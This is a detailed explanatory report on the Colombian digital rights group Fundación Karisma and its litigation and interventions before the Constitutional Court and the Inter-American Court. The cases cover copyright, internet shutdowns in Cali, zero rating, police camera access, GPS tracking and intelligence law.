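# Fundación Karisma before the Colombian Constitutional Court: its interventions and strategic litigation

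## Karisma and the routes to the Constitutional Court

Fundación Karisma is a digital rights organisation in Bogotá, Colombia. It researches how the Colombian state and internet companies use technology, comments on bills in Congress, trains activists and journalists in digital security, and takes part in court cases. The most important court for its litigation is the Constitutional Court (Corte Constitucional), which has nine judges. The 1991 Constitution created the court to strike down unconstitutional laws and make the final decision on claims about fundamental rights. Karisma sometimes sues and sometimes files an intervention, a written or oral opinion from someone who is not a party, which lawyers elsewhere would call an amicus curiae brief.

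Karisma turned 20 in 2023, so it was founded in 2003. In her farewell letter (Fundación Karisma, 2024), Carolina Botero counts herself among the founders but gives her father, Héctor Botero, most of the credit for starting it. It began as a small local organisation working on education through technology. She began to take over from him in 2014, turned the mission towards digital rights, and stayed as director until 2024. The shift had started earlier, since by 2012 she had already signed an opinion to the Constitutional Court as head of a Karisma group called Law, Internet and Society. Catalina Moreno Arocha and Juan Diego Castañeda have co-directed Karisma since February 2024.

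Under Botero, Karisma also created K+Lab, a digital security and privacy laboratory. *Informe de gestión 2024*, Karisma's annual report (Castañeda, Moreno Arocha and Rodríguez), says that the organisation, which has many lawyers, also wants technologists because they can tell whether a rule can do what its drafters hope and can spot risks in a system that a non-specialist would miss. According to the report, Karisma uses their findings to try to persuade judges, Congress and the executive, among others.

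According to the same report, Karisma had an income of about USD 727,000 in 2024 and spent about USD 881,000, covering the gap with institutional funds. Project and cooperation grants from funders such as Privacy International, Internews and Global Partners Digital made up 66.2% of its income. Core funding, which is not tied to a project, fell from 20.4% of income in 2023 to 9.8% in 2024, and the report lists a single core funder, Wellspring Philanthropic Fund.

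Google Colombia and Meta are also on the list of contributors, which matters because Karisma intervenes in cases about online platforms. Google Colombia is the only name under private-sector funds, which made up 2.3% of income, or roughly USD 17,000. Meta is listed with the Global Giving Foundation under company donations, which made up 3.7%, or roughly USD 27,000. The two companies therefore supplied at most about 6% of the year's income. Karisma could carry on without that money, but anyone reading its opinions in platform cases should know about it.

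### The tutela

A tutela is a fast court action that anyone can file to protect a fundamental right. The claimant needs no lawyer and can go to an ordinary judge, who has ten days to decide. Most tutelas are filed against a public authority. Private companies can be defendants too, for instance when they provide a public service or when the claimant has no real means of defence against them, so a dispute with an internet platform can become a constitutional case. To use a tutela, the claimant must have no other effective legal remedy or must need urgent protection against irreparable harm.

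The losing side has three days to appeal, and a higher judge then has twenty days to confirm or reverse the ruling. The file then goes to the Constitutional Court, whether or not anyone appealed. Two of the Court's judges choose a small fraction of these cases to re-examine, a step known as selection for review. No claimant has a right to be selected. Someone can therefore lose twice without the Court reviewing their case, while a case that looks minor can be selected because it raises a question the judges want to settle.

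A chamber of three judges normally decides the selected cases, though the full Court takes some of them. The ruling can overturn the lower judges' decisions and order an authority to act, often by a deadline. It formally binds only the parties, but lower judges are expected to follow its reasoning in later cases, so an organisation may care about a tutela long after the original problem has gone away. The case on internet shutdowns and the case on a judge's use of ChatGPT both reached the Court by this route.

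### Challenging a law, and review without a lawsuit

Any Colombian citizen may bring a constitutional challenge against the text of a law, whether or not the law has harmed them. The right belongs to individual citizens, so an organisation must act through its people. The Court's judgments therefore list Botero and her colleagues as "citizens" even when they write on Karisma's behalf.

The claimant has to name the provisions being challenged and the articles of the Constitution they allegedly violate, and give reasons, which are called "charges". A single judge, the reporting judge, reviews the charges first and can admit some and reject others. Ministries, companies, universities and citizens can then intervene for or against the law, and the reporting judge can also invite experts to give an opinion. The inspector general (Procurador General), who heads the office that oversees public officials,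 must give an opinion as well. Finally, the full Court votes. It can uphold the law or strike it down, and either decision applies to everyone in the country. It can also choose conditional constitutionality, which keeps the law in force only if it is interpreted as the Court specifies.

Some bills go to the Court without any lawsuit. The Constitution reserves certain subjects, above all the regulation of fundamental rights, for statutory laws, which need an absolute majority in Congress. For example, Congress must use a statutory law to regulate the right of petition, the right to put a request to the authorities (Corte Constitucional, *Sentencia C-818/11*, 2011). The Court automatically reviews the procedure and content of every statutory bill after Congress passes it and before the president signs it. Citizens can intervene here too, and they can address a wider range of issues than in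 a lawsuit because no claimant's charges limit what the judges may examine.

An intervener in a constitutional challenge faces strict limits. It can supply arguments, evidence and comparisons with foreign law, and can ask for a particular outcome, but it cannot add a charge of its own or revive one that the reporting judge has rejected. The Court does not have to respond to its submissions. Karisma encountered all of these limits in one of its earliest cases.

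### The case against Law 1520

Law 1520 of 13 April 2012 changed Colombian copyright law to meet commitments in the country's trade agreement with the United States. Opponents called it Lleras Law 2.0, after an earlier internet copyright bill associated with the minister Germán Vargas Lleras. Article 6 extended copyright held by companies and other legal persons from 50 years to 70. Article 13 banned the retransmission of television signals over the internet without the right holder's permission. Other articles dealt with digital locks on protected works, criminal penalties, and the information a court could demand from an infringer.

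Senator Camilo Romero sued four days later. Global Voices, an online outlet that follows citizen media, reported in October 2012 that Karisma had joined other organisations in supporting his lawsuit. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-069/13* (2013), which closed Romero's case, lists Botero and three other citizens but does not name Karisma. Two of the three were from the Fundación para la Libertad de Prensa (FLIP), a press freedom organisation.

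Their main target in that case was Law 1520's definition of *lucro* (profit) as any gain or benefit that a person draws from something. Botero and the others argued that enjoying a work is also a benefit, so the law could expose people to penalties for purely personal use. The technology ministry answered that the word does not appear in the criminal offences. The inspector general did not oppose the law in general, but he saw a real problem with the definition, because a teacher who illustrates a class with someone else's material benefits from it, and so does a journalist or a politician. He asked the Court to declare the definition conditionally constitutional, on a reading that limited it to copyright and did not apply it to consumers' rights.

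The four citizens also argued against the longer copyright term. The Court could not consider that argument in Romero's case, because the reporting judge had already rejected his charge against article 6 after he failed to correct it in time, and the full Court had refused to reverse that decision.

Karisma did intervene, jointly with FLIP, in a separate challenge by another senator, Jorge Enrique Robledo, which decided the fate of the law. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-011/13* (2013) summarises their intervention, which asked the judges to strike down articles 6 and 13. On article 6, the two organisations said that the extra twenty years restricted access to information and freedom of expression without a valid constitutional reason, and would benefit the companies holding the rights rather than the people who create. They asked the Court to apply proportionality, the test of whether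 a limit on a right has a legitimate aim, is needed to reach it, and does more good than harm. In their version of the test, a limit on expression must answer a pressing social need and be the mildest measure available.

Their case against article 13 rested on its opening words, which ban retransmission "notwithstanding" the state's power to create exceptions to copyright. Karisma and FLIP read this as cancelling the balance that exceptions provide. On their reading, a teacher who retransmitted part of a broadcast for a class could be breaking the law, although Colombian and Andean rules already allowed educational uses. They also objected that the article stopped the state from creating new exceptions and that it might amount to prior censorship. The national copyright office said the article repeated a long-standing prohibition and the old exceptions, including the one for teaching, still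 applied. If the office was right, much of the objection fails. But the wording gives Karisma's reading real support, and a teacher could not have been sure whether showing a clip was legal.

Most interventions in Robledo's case opposed Karisma's position. Nine defended the law, including those of three ministries, the satellite television company DirecTV and an association of record producers, while six attacked it. One of the six came from professors and students in a human rights programme at the Universidad de los Andes, who raised points that Robledo had not, such as the lack of any exception for people with disabilities. The Corte Constitucional declined to study these additional objections because, in a citizen's challenge, the claimant's charges define what it may examine. Karisma and FLIP had avoided this difficulty by attacking the two articles that Robledo had singled out.

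Besides his complaints about rights, Robledo argued that the wrong committees of Congress had debated the bill and that a law touching fundamental rights should have been a statutory law. The judges decided to take these two procedural complaints first and to consider articles 6 and 13 only if both failed. Several interveners had argued that the charges about rights were too weak to deserve an answer. The Court found those charges capable of raising a genuine constitutional controversy, but Karisma's arguments got no further than that.

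On 23 January 2013 the Court struck down the whole of Law 1520 because the Second Committees of the Senate and the House had no competence to approve the bill in first debate (Corte Constitucional, *Comunicado No. 01*, 2013, heading). *Se cae la ley de derechos de autor* (Rodríguez, 2013), a summary from the Universidad Externado in Bogotá, sets out the reasoning. Colombian law assigns intellectual property to the First Committees, and trade and treaties to the Second. The government had argued that a bill implementing a trade agreement could reasonably go to the Second. The majority replied that the bill's subject was copyright, and that the setting in which Congress adopts a rule should not be confused with the rule's subject. It relied on a 2002 decision that struck down another copyright law for going through the wrong committees, a defect the Court treated as irreparable. Two judges,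 Mauricio González Cuervo and Luis Guillermo Guerrero Pérez, dissented because they saw the law as a matter of international policy.

The January ruling left the Corte Constitucional nothing to decide in Romero's case, so on 13 February the court referred back to that ruling. It did the same with a further challenge in March, according to the case notes attached to the Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 1520 de 2012* (2012).

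In Robledo's case, Karisma asked the Court to strike down two articles of the law, and the Court struck down the whole law. But the argument that succeeded was about committees, which the Court's summary of the Karisma and FLIP intervention does not mention. Robledo, the Los Andes group and several individual citizens made that argument. The Court did not rule in C-011 that a 70-year term is disproportionate or that the Constitution protects a teacher's use of television online, so it would be a mistake to cite the decision for either point. It is not obvious that the Court would have ruled that way. The trade ministry had pointed out that in 2008 the Court upheld the law approving the trade agreement, which in the ministry's view already contained the same rules.

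If the Court strikes down a law because of the way it was passed, Congress can pass the same text again through the right committee. The constitutional ban on re-enacting a law applies to texts that the Court struck down because of their content. Congress legislated on copyright again in 2018 with Law 1915, which made further amendments to the country's 1982 copyright statute.

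## Internet access and online expression

In 2021 Karisma went to court as a claimant over internet cuts in Cali during that year's mass protests. It won, although the judges did not find that the state had caused the cuts.

### The internet cuts in Cali

The protests began on 28 April 2021 with a national strike against President Iván Duque's tax reform. The government sent soldiers to patrol Cali with the police. Residents used social media to organise and to share videos that, according to the claimants, showed police using firearms against civilians. NetBlocks, a British internet monitoring organisation, recorded a disruption in the city from about 4:30 p.m. on 4 May until the next morning, with connectivity falling by up to 25%. Its data showed problems on both mobile and fixed networks, but not where they started or why.

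On 13 May, during the protests, Botero filed a tutela for Karisma. Her co-claimants were the heads of FLIP, the internet and society centre at the Universidad del Rosario, and El Veinte, which defends journalists and social media users. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-372 de 2023* (2023) names the defendants as the defence ministry, the army, the police, the technology ministry (MinTIC) and the National Spectrum Agency, which monitors radio frequency use. Fundación Karisma's 2023 annual report also lists the communications regulator, but the judgment does not.

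The claimants wanted the spectrum agency to report the causes of the cuts, and they wanted the security forces to say whether they had interfered with the internet and on what legal basis. They also asked the judges to forbid such interference during protests and to order a protocol for keeping people online.

MinTIC had already said in two press releases that vandals had damaged an underground cable, leaving about 7,000 subscribers without fibre service. It also said that a transmission node then lost power on 5 May because the electricity company had disconnected the supply near a vandalised petrol station. The node failure cannot explain the disruption NetBlocks measured, since operators reported the failure from 8 p.m., hours after that disruption had ended. The cable damage might explain part of it, but MinTIC had only passed on what the operators told it.

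The claimants suspected the use of signal jammers, which block radio signals in an area, including those of mobile phones. They produced a 2019 army purchase contract and police accounts that listed such equipment. Journalists from a local outlet, Canal 2, had told FLIP that on 7 and 10 May their phones lost signal within about 100 metres of riot police vehicles and recovered it when they moved away. This was the most specific evidence in the case, but it concerns later days than the NetBlocks data. The spectrum agency had taken no measurements with portable equipment in Cali, and its fixed monitoring station had reported no interference. Karisma tried to check for jammers during the strike but failed because of the danger and because it did not know where or when the problems had occurred.

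Temblores, an NGO that records police violence, supported the claimants. It had counted 22 power or internet cuts at protests across the country, and had recorded an average of about 158 cases of police violence on days with cuts, compared with about 40 on other days. Deliberate blocking would produce that pattern, but ordinary disorder would too if the most violent days also brought the most damage to cables and power lines.

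A juvenile criminal court in Cali rejected the tutela in July 2021, and the city's superior tribunal upheld the ruling that November. Both courts reasoned that contracts for jammers do not show that anyone used the jammers. The defence ministry, the army and the police did not reply to the first court.

The army and the police replied to the Constitutional Court in August 2022. The army's counterintelligence command said it had bought one signal blocker in 2019, for a different city. Police intelligence reported 13 devices with a range of six metres, all obsolete or awaiting disposal. The Cali police had one with a range of 30 metres for bomb disposal, but said it was broken in May 2021. On these figures, which came from the forces under suspicion, no police device could have cut off a phone 100 metres away.

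Karisma also sought pressure from abroad. That same month, Karisma, CEJIL (a regional human rights law organisation) and ISUR (the Rosario centre) asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights for a hearing on internet access during protests in Colombia, in *Solicitud de audiencia sobre la protección a la libertad de expresión* (2022).

### Judgment T-372 of 2023

A three-judge chamber decided the case on 20 September 2023. José Fernando Reyes Cuartas's first draft did not win a majority, so Natalia Ángel Cabo took over the drafting and he dissented. The majority agreed with the lower courts that the evidence did not prove deliberate interference by the security forces. It still found that the government had violated the claimants' rights to freedom of expression, assembly and association by not giving the public truthful and complete information about the cuts and the jammers.

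The Constitutional Court treated internet access as a fundamental right. The state must therefore not interfere with it unlawfully, and Congress must decide how far the state has to provide it. The Court recognised that citizens have almost no means of proving that someone switched on a jammer. It therefore placed a heavier duty of transparency on the state, but did not presume that the security forces had used a jammer. When people report blocking, the authorities must respond promptly with technical, up-to-date and accessible information. MinTIC's press releases did not meet this duty because they repeated the operators' reports without a technical investigation, and the security forces had said nothing about jammers before the case reached the Court.

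Karisma and its allies had argued much the same. They had told the judges that requiring them to prove interference was excessive. Drawing on international standards, they had also asked for technical, up-to-date and accessible information, in nearly the same words. The Court also rejected the tribunal's view that they should first have sent MinTIC a formal request. A pandemic decree had extended the reply deadline to 30 working days, which was too slow while the protests were under way.

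The Court is more cautious about shutdowns than some of the standards it cites. A 2011 joint declaration by four international free-expression officials states that nothing can justify cutting off a population's internet, not even national security. The Court rules out restrictions "in principle", including for public order, but leaves room for them on national security grounds if a law sets out their scope and they are necessary and proportionate.

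The existing jammer rules are much looser than that. Resolution 2774 of 2013, amended by Resolution 1823 of 2018, lets the security forces use jammers without MinTIC's permission in cases "related to public security". The Court considered this wording too generic but left the rule in force, noting that no authority had relied on it in the case.

The judges gave MinTIC and the defence ministry five days to answer the public's questions. These two ministries and the spectrum agency then had six months to investigate and publish their findings. The report had to establish:

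- when and where the internet failed, and whether power cuts and cable theft explained every reported failure;
- how many jammers the security forces owned, and their range;
- whether the forces had used them in Cali, where and for how long;
- whether the rules on buying and using jammers met free-expression standards.

Within the same six months, the three bodies had to bring the jammer rules into line with the Constitution. The Court also urged Congress to legislate. It did not order the protest protocol the claimants had requested, or a complete ban on jammers at demonstrations.

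### How the government responded

In *Informe cumplimiento sentencia T-372 de 2023*, MinTIC's acting legal director, Olga Emilia de la Hoz Valle (2024), told the Court on 27 March 2024 that the ministry had complied with every order on time. Her own account makes that hard to accept, because she cites a post on X by the minister, Mauricio Lizcano, as the public answer due within five days. In it, Lizcano announced an investigation into whether anyone had suspended the internet and, if so, who gave the order, but he answered none of the questions and did not mention jammers.

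The investigation opened in October 2023 and closed on 15 March 2024. It attributed the failures to power cuts, vandalism and disorder that kept repair crews away, and found no information about misuse of jammers. But its purpose was to decide whether to sanction telecoms companies. On jammers, it set out to identify unauthorised users "other than those exempted", and the security forces do not need permission, so it was badly suited to answering the Court's main question. De la Hoz Valle does not say how many jammers the forces have, give their ranges or assess the harm to free expression.

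MinTIC and the spectrum agency questioned the police and the military. In a document accompanying its proposed new jammer rule, MinTIC concluded that it could not determine that the forces had used jammers to restrict the internet on 4, 5 or 6 May. It based this largely on trust in their answers, relying on article 83 of the Constitution, which concerns good faith. MinTIC therefore found no proof of jamming on those days but did not rule it out, and its conclusion does not cover 7 and 10 May, the days of the Canal 2 reports.

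The new rule was only a draft, which the ministry published for comment on the day of the compliance report. According to de la Hoz Valle, it would forbid state bodies to use jammers in ways that limit free expression, assembly or association at protests. The title of MinTIC's *Por la cual se modifica el artículo 5º de la Resolución 2274* refers to rewriting the exemption in the 2013 resolution, whose number it gets wrong, and repealing the 2018 one. Because the rule was still a draft, both resolutions remained in force when the six months ran out. The Court had also asked for clear rules on when officers may use a jammer, but a general prohibition would leave them to judge for themselves whether a jammer was limiting someone's rights.

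### Zero rating

El Veinte, Karisma's ally in the Cali case, also brought a constitutional challenge, case D-14516, to part of article 56 of Law 1450 of 2011. The article contains Colombia's rule on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all content, sites and services alike. The challenge was aimed at zero rating, in which a mobile plan exempts chosen apps from the customer's data allowance while other apps and sites still count against it.

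Fundación Karisma asked for conditional constitutionality, while El Veinte wanted an end to every form of zero rating. *Intervención dentro del proceso D-14516*, the text of Karisma's statement at the public hearing, limits the request for a declaration of unconstitutionality to plans that favour particular content, apps or services. Karisma would still allow operators to give away data in a particular area or at particular hours, such as between 1 and 5 a.m.

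If an operator offers free data before dawn, customers can use it for anything, but if it makes only five apps free, the operator chooses for them. This most affects people who cannot afford data for other apps and sites. Karisma told the judges that most Colombians use prepaid plans and spend between 10,000 and 30,000 pesos a month, so the poorest customers connect mainly to the free apps. It also objected to operators zero-rating their own services and to "sponsored data", where a company pays an operator to make its app free. Karisma did not know whether sponsored data existed in Colombia, but thought the law allowed it.

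Supporters of these plans say they give some connectivity to people who would otherwise have little or none, and that a ban would hurt the most vulnerable. Operators can also use the plans to compete for customers. Karisma called the first argument a false dilemma, because free apps don't make the rest of the internet cheaper or extend coverage. On competition, it argued that the plans no longer set operators apart, because nearly all of them now offered much the same free apps. It added that a company that dropped the popular apps would lose customers.

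Karisma's argument about choice is stronger than its evidence about connectivity. It had no answer when the Court asked whether zero rating leads people to buy more data. It offered no figures on network investment, saying there was no evidence to give because the kind of zero rating it favoured did not exist in Colombia. Its claim that ending the present plans would not widen the digital divide is therefore a prediction. If operators withdrew the free apps without offering larger data allowances, some prepaid customers would lose a service they use every day. Karisma's proposal carries less of that risk than a full ban, because operators could replace the free apps with free data, but it would not require them to do so.

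At the hearing, Karisma said that article 56 permits discriminatory plans. This is somewhat at odds with a 2017 study by Karisma, which argued that if the Colombian rule forbids discrimination by the origin or ownership of traffic, operators were already breaking it by favouring specific apps rather than general types of service. Conditional constitutionality would remove the doubt by making the prohibition on such discrimination the only valid reading. Karisma wanted the Court to add that zero-rating offers must not involve exclusive deals, paid-for content or the operator's own content. It also asked for advertising that lets customers compare the price of each plan.

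### Esperanza Gómez and Meta

Another case was against Meta, which owns some of the most widely zero-rated apps. Esperanza Gómez brought a tutela after the company closed her Instagram account, which had more than five million followers. At a technical session before the Constitutional Court in 2022, Karisma argued that a company may set rules for its platform but must respect human rights when it applies them. It also asked the judges to weigh Gómez's right to work. Meta is listed among Karisma's contributors for 2024.

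A municipal criminal court in Cali declared the tutela inadmissible on 17 February 2023, so the dispute was partly about whether a user could bring such a claim against a platform. The Corte Constitucional (2025) reviewed that decision in judgment T-256, dated 12 June 2025 and made public in September.

Most earlier cases involved people asking platforms to take down posts about them. In T-229 of 2020, a man wanted a YouTube video removed. The Court refused, and in T-372 it cited that decision for the principle that private companies and digital platforms may not censor what circulates online. The principle helps a user whose account a platform has closed, but a platform that enforces published rules can say that it is moderating and not censoring, and Karisma accepted that it may have rules. The harder question is how clear those rules must be and how the company must treat someone who depends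 on an account for a living.

### Digital gender violence

Karisma's concern for free expression also shaped its response to judgment T-280 of 2022, in which the Constitutional Court urged Congress to legislate on digital gender violence. A senator then invited outside groups to help draft a bill, and Fundación Karisma attended several working meetings. It agreed with some proposals but disagreed with many. It wanted the law to focus on victims, including their care and reparation. It opposed measures to unmask anonymous social media profiles and opposed giving authorities the power to block content.

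Anonymity is the most difficult of these points. A woman threatened by an anonymous account may be unable to act against the person responsible without a name. But women also use anonymous accounts to report abuse, and a power to unmask users could expose them to the people they accuse. The bill passed its second debate in December 2023. Karisma campaigned against it in 2024, and Congress shelved it that June before the final debate, leaving the Court's request unanswered.

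Karisma had more success with a separate statutory bill on violence against women in politics. It asked Congress to recognise digital attacks as a form of this violence, but to exclude public-interest information revealed by journalists and citizen watchdogs. Congress passed the bill and sent it to the Constitutional Court for automatic review, and Karisma submitted comments to the Court in December 2023.

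## Surveillance and personal data

Article 15 of the Colombian Constitution contains two rights that limit surveillance. The right to privacy protects personal and family life from intrusion by the state and other people. Habeas data is the right to know, correct and control the personal data that others hold about you. Under Law 1581 of 2012, which implements habeas data, anyone who handles personal data must have a legitimate purpose, tell the person what it is, and limit who sees the data. They must also get the person's consent first, unless a law or a court order makes it unnecessary.

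Neither right is absolute, so the Constitutional Court uses a proportionality test to decide how far the state can intrude. For serious intrusions, it applies a strict version of the test. The state's aim must be compelling, the measure must help achieve it, there must be no less harmful alternative, and the benefits must outweigh the damage to rights.

### Police access to private cameras

Law 2197 of January 2022, a public security law, added a one-sentence provision to the Police Code. Its article 48 allowed the National Police to access the closed-circuit cameras of private security systems for "prevention, identification or prosecution" and set no other conditions.

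Juan Manuel López Molina brought a constitutional challenge to the article. He asked the Court to declare it conditionally constitutional rather than strike it down, so that the police would need permission from a judge or from whoever was entitled to give it. The reporting judge admitted his charge about private information but rejected the part about semi-public and semi-private places, which López Molina had failed to correct.

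Karisma supported him. According to the summary of its intervention in the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-406/22* (2022), it accepted that fighting crime and helping investigations were reasonable aims. Its objection came at the last step of the test, where it found three safeguards missing:

- The article treated all footage alike, although private and sensitive information needs more protection.
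- It ignored habeas data. If footage can be linked to a particular person, it is personal data, and the police are processing that data when they access it.
- It gave no protection to privacy in any type of place. People expect less privacy in a shopping centre than at home, but in Karisma's view they never lose all of it.

Karisma asked the Court to keep the article on condition that the police followed eight data protection principles, including a defined purpose, restricted circulation and an expiry date for the data. It took the principles from C-094 of 2020, in which the Court had imposed them on a neighbouring article about linking cameras to a police network. Karisma added that the police would need either the consent of the person concerned or a judicial or administrative order. Because an administrative order need not come from a judge, this was a weaker safeguard than the Justice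 Ministry's proposal, which required prior judicial authorisation whenever access could affect fundamental rights.

The Court ruled on 17 November 2022. It considered prevention separately from identification and prosecution because it thought the three uses intruded on rights to different degrees.

The Constitutional Court struck down the word "prevention". It agreed that preventing crime is a compelling aim, but found the term so vague that the police could not follow the data protection rules while acting on it. The police cannot tell people exactly why they are watching if the law does not define the purpose. They also cannot ask for informed consent, because asking would defeat the point of prevention.

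The Court was also worried that the police could use the footage to reconstruct people's routines and predict their movements. They could do this by combining facial recognition and machine learning with video from lifts, car parks and the entrances of housing complexes, and with metadata such as the time and place of recording. The Court cited a warning by Karisma and the Universidad Libre that this would turn the police into a "panoptic" body, after the prison design in which a guard can watch every inmate. It cited them again for the point that privacy keeps some protection everywhere. Article 48 neither mentioned facial recognition nor ruled it out, so this part of the reasoning is about a possible future use.

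The judges found no solid evidence that police access would reduce crime. They cited the Chinese city of Taiyuan, which has about 120 cameras per 1,000 inhabitants and a crime index of 51.47%. This is weak evidence, because a single city's score shows little about the effect of cameras, and the case concerned police access to cameras that people had already installed. The better argument is that nobody had shown a benefit large enough to justify such a deep intrusion. The summary of Karisma's intervention doesn't address whether cameras work, so the Court seems to have gone further than Karisma on this point.

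The Court upheld access for identification and prosecution, with conditions. Only officers acting as judicial police, who investigate crimes under the direction of the prosecutor's office (Fiscalía), can use it. They need an open criminal investigation and prior authorisation from the competent judicial authority, and they must follow criminal procedure and the data protection principles.

The exceptions grew between the announcement and the final text. The Corte Constitucional's *Comunicado 38* (2022), issued on the day of the ruling, had a single exception, for people caught committing a crime, and allowed a judge to review those cases afterwards. The order in the full judgment also exempts urgent acts and "other actions" that do not require prior judicial authorisation. This last exception is open-ended because its scope depends on what criminal procedure law requires at the time. The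 order no longer mentions later review, although the reasoning still allows a judge to step in afterwards in urgent cases and when someone is caught in the act.

Antonio José Lizarazo Ocampo dissented in part. He would have kept police access for prevention, subject only to the data protection conditions from 2020, because he saw prevention as central to police work and thought that prior judicial authorisation would hamper it considerably. In his view, the article covered cameras run by private security services but not recordings made in a purely personal or domestic setting. Even on that reading, the police could probably have watched the shared areas of a guarded apartment block without any suspicion of a crime.

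The Court went further than Karisma had asked. It removed a power that Karisma would have allowed under conditions, and it did not accept an administrative order as a substitute for judicial authorisation. On the second point, the Court drew on the Justice Ministry's intervention and earlier case law.

### A journalist's protection vehicle

Journalist Claudia Julieta Duque travels in vehicles assigned to her by the National Protection Unit (UNP), the state agency that protects people at risk. She filed a tutela against the UNP because the vehicles carried GPS devices. According to a press bulletin from the Corte Constitucional (2023), she believed the agency was violating her rights to habeas data, privacy, free expression, professional secrecy, security and dignity. The Court selected her case for review in August 2022.

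Karisma argued that nobody had shown constant tracking to be necessary. Under the proportionality test, a measure is necessary only if no less harmful one would achieve the same aim. A tracker can help find a vehicle after an attack or a kidnapping. But a permanent record of a journalist's movements can reveal her sources, and it would be dangerous in the hands of the people threatening her. The agency cannot know when an emergency will begin, which is a good reason to keep the device switched on but a much weaker reason to store months of location data or let many officials see it.

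In *Sentencia T-294 de 2023*, the Corte Constitucional called on both the UNP and the Fiscalía to act. It urged the UNP's director to take whatever steps he thought appropriate to ensure that staff and contractors followed the agency's own data protection policy. This is softer than an order because the director chooses the steps. It also concerns compliance with existing rules, so it does not by itself limit how often the agency can record a vehicle's position.

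The judgment's headnotes are more demanding and set conditions for an official agreement that affects people's privacy. Such an agreement must go no further than its function strictly requires, use the least invasive means, be open to supervision and give people a way to complain. It must not involve intercepting or recording communications, which would need a prior court order. The condition about the least invasive means is the necessity requirement that Karisma relied on.

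### CAJAR v. Colombia

Karisma has also argued about surveillance before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, in a case that came from the José Alvear Restrepo Lawyers' Collective (CAJAR), a group of Colombian human rights lawyers. The court, which applies the American Convention on Human Rights, cannot strike down a Colombian law, but it can find that Colombia has violated the Convention and order it to change the law.

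In 2022 Karisma filed a joint brief on Colombia's intelligence law with three foreign organisations: Article 19, which defends free expression, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, and Privacy International, which was also one of Karisma's funders in 2024. The law, Law 1621 of 2013, sets out what the intelligence services may do. Two of its articles became central to the later dispute in Colombia:

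- Article 17 allows intelligence agencies to monitor the electromagnetic spectrum, which carries radio and mobile phone signals. It states that monitoring is not interception, so the agencies do not need a judge's permission. They must destroy any information that does not serve the purposes of the law.
- Article 33 keeps the agencies' documents secret for up to 30 years, and the president can add 15 more.

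The Inter-American Court ruled against Colombia on 18 October 2023. The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-369/25* (2025) reproduces the ruling's main passages when it sets out the arguments of citizens who later relied on them. The regional court held that a judge must authorise any surveillance of communications, whether individual or large-scale, and must set its manner, duration and scope. It also held that a state must base the classification of a document on its contents, not merely on the fact that an intelligence agency holds it.

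The second ruling matters for both personal data and press freedom. The regional court recognised a right to informational self-determination, which is close to habeas data, and found that blanket secrecy could be used to restrict it. People cannot correct a false entry in an intelligence file if they cannot find out that the file exists.

According to Sur's *CAJAR vs. Colombia*, a Colombian account of the judgment, the regional court issued 16 reparation orders. One requires Colombia to amend Law 1621 and a related 2017 decree so that secrecy depends on the specific content of the information.

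### The reform bills

Law 1621 is a statutory law, so Congress needs another statutory law to amend it. Karisma advised on a reform bill in 2024. The Senado's *Ponencia Positiva para primer debate del Proyecto de Ley Estatutaria No. 225* (2024), dated 1 October, recommended the bill for first debate. According to its title, the bill aimed to strengthen human rights protection and the legal framework for the intelligence services, and to improve the system for purging their data and archives.

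That bill almost certainly lapsed. Congress has to pass a statutory law within a single legislative year, which ends on 20 June, and by August 2025 the Gaceta del Congreso had published a new bill, *Proyecto de Ley Estatutaria número 233 de 2025 Cámara* (2025). Its title is nearly the same but leaves out the system for purging data. Its first article states the aim of strengthening control and supervision of intelligence work. On 24 September 2025 the Cámara de Representantes' *Informe de Ponencia Positiva para primer debate del Proyecto de Ley Estatutaria* (2025) recommended this bill for first debate too. It had until June 2026 to pass, and it is unclear whether it got any further. The defence ministry has said that the regional court's deadline for changing the law also fell in 2026.

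Karisma also filed a brief with Ecuador's Constitutional Court in August 2025 (case 86-25-IN). Ecuador is a party to the American Convention, so lawyers there can rely on the CAJAR judgment too.

### The intelligence law returns to the Constitutional Court

Without waiting for Congress, six citizens challenged the constitutionality of parts of articles 17 and 33. The Constitutional Court had approved both articles in 2012 when it reviewed the bill, but the citizens argued that the CAJAR judgment had changed the standard by which the Court should judge the law. The Court invited Karisma to give its opinion, and Karisma replied jointly with the internet and society centre at the Universidad del Rosario.

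Karisma opposed the challenge to article 17, which is surprising after its part in the CAJAR case. The two organisations asked the Court not to rule, because the claimants had relied on conjecture about what monitoring involves. They also said that monitoring differs from interception and does not necessarily intrude on private life. If the judges required authorisation, they would have to design the whole procedure themselves, although the Constitution leaves the regulation of intelligence work to Congress.

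Monitoring the spectrum is technically different from intercepting communications. The National Spectrum Agency told the Court that it monitors the spectrum to check that transmitters follow the rules, and that this gives it no access to the content of messages. Interception requires someone to demodulate or decode the signal. The technology ministry compared monitoring to watching traffic on a motorway, and interception to searching the cars.

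Other privacy groups still wanted judicial oversight. Escuela de Privacidad accepted that monitoring does not capture the content of communications, but said that it still collects private information about them and the devices used. Analysts can combine this information with other data, using machine learning if necessary, to identify people. Escuela de Privacidad therefore wanted a judge to authorise monitoring. CAJAR proposed a narrower rule. The authorities could look for unauthorised use of the spectrum and listen to open transmissions without a judge's permission, but would need it to access private ones.

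Escuela de Privacidad's argument is hard to reconcile with Karisma's. In the camera case, Karisma had warned about a panoptic police force, and the Court had used that warning in a passage about the metadata attached to video. Data about phones and their signals can expose someone's habits in the same way. An intelligence service checking frequencies also differs from a technical agency doing so, because the service's job is to find out about people and threats. Karisma's best point was that deleting a few words from article 17 would not have created a workable system of judicial control.

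Karisma sided with the claimants on article 33. It argued that the law never defines "defence and national security", the aim meant to justify secrecy. Without a definition, it said, an agency cannot properly explain why it is withholding a document, and a judge cannot test whether the secrecy is proportionate. Karisma urged the Court to set criteria for what the agencies may keep secret. The claimants read the article as covering cleaning contracts, visitor logs and the agencies' general budgets. The National Intelligence Directorate, one of the agencies the law covers, answered that an agency must still give reasons whenever it invokes secrecy.

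On 3 September 2025 the Court declined to rule on either article. It found that the claimants had misread article 17, which expressly separates monitoring from interception, and had not shown how the CAJAR judgment affected the Court's 2012 interpretation. It also considered their arguments on article 33 too general. Karisma got the outcome it wanted on article 17, and the Court shared its view that the charge did not rest on what the law provides, but Karisma did not get the criteria it had requested on article 33.

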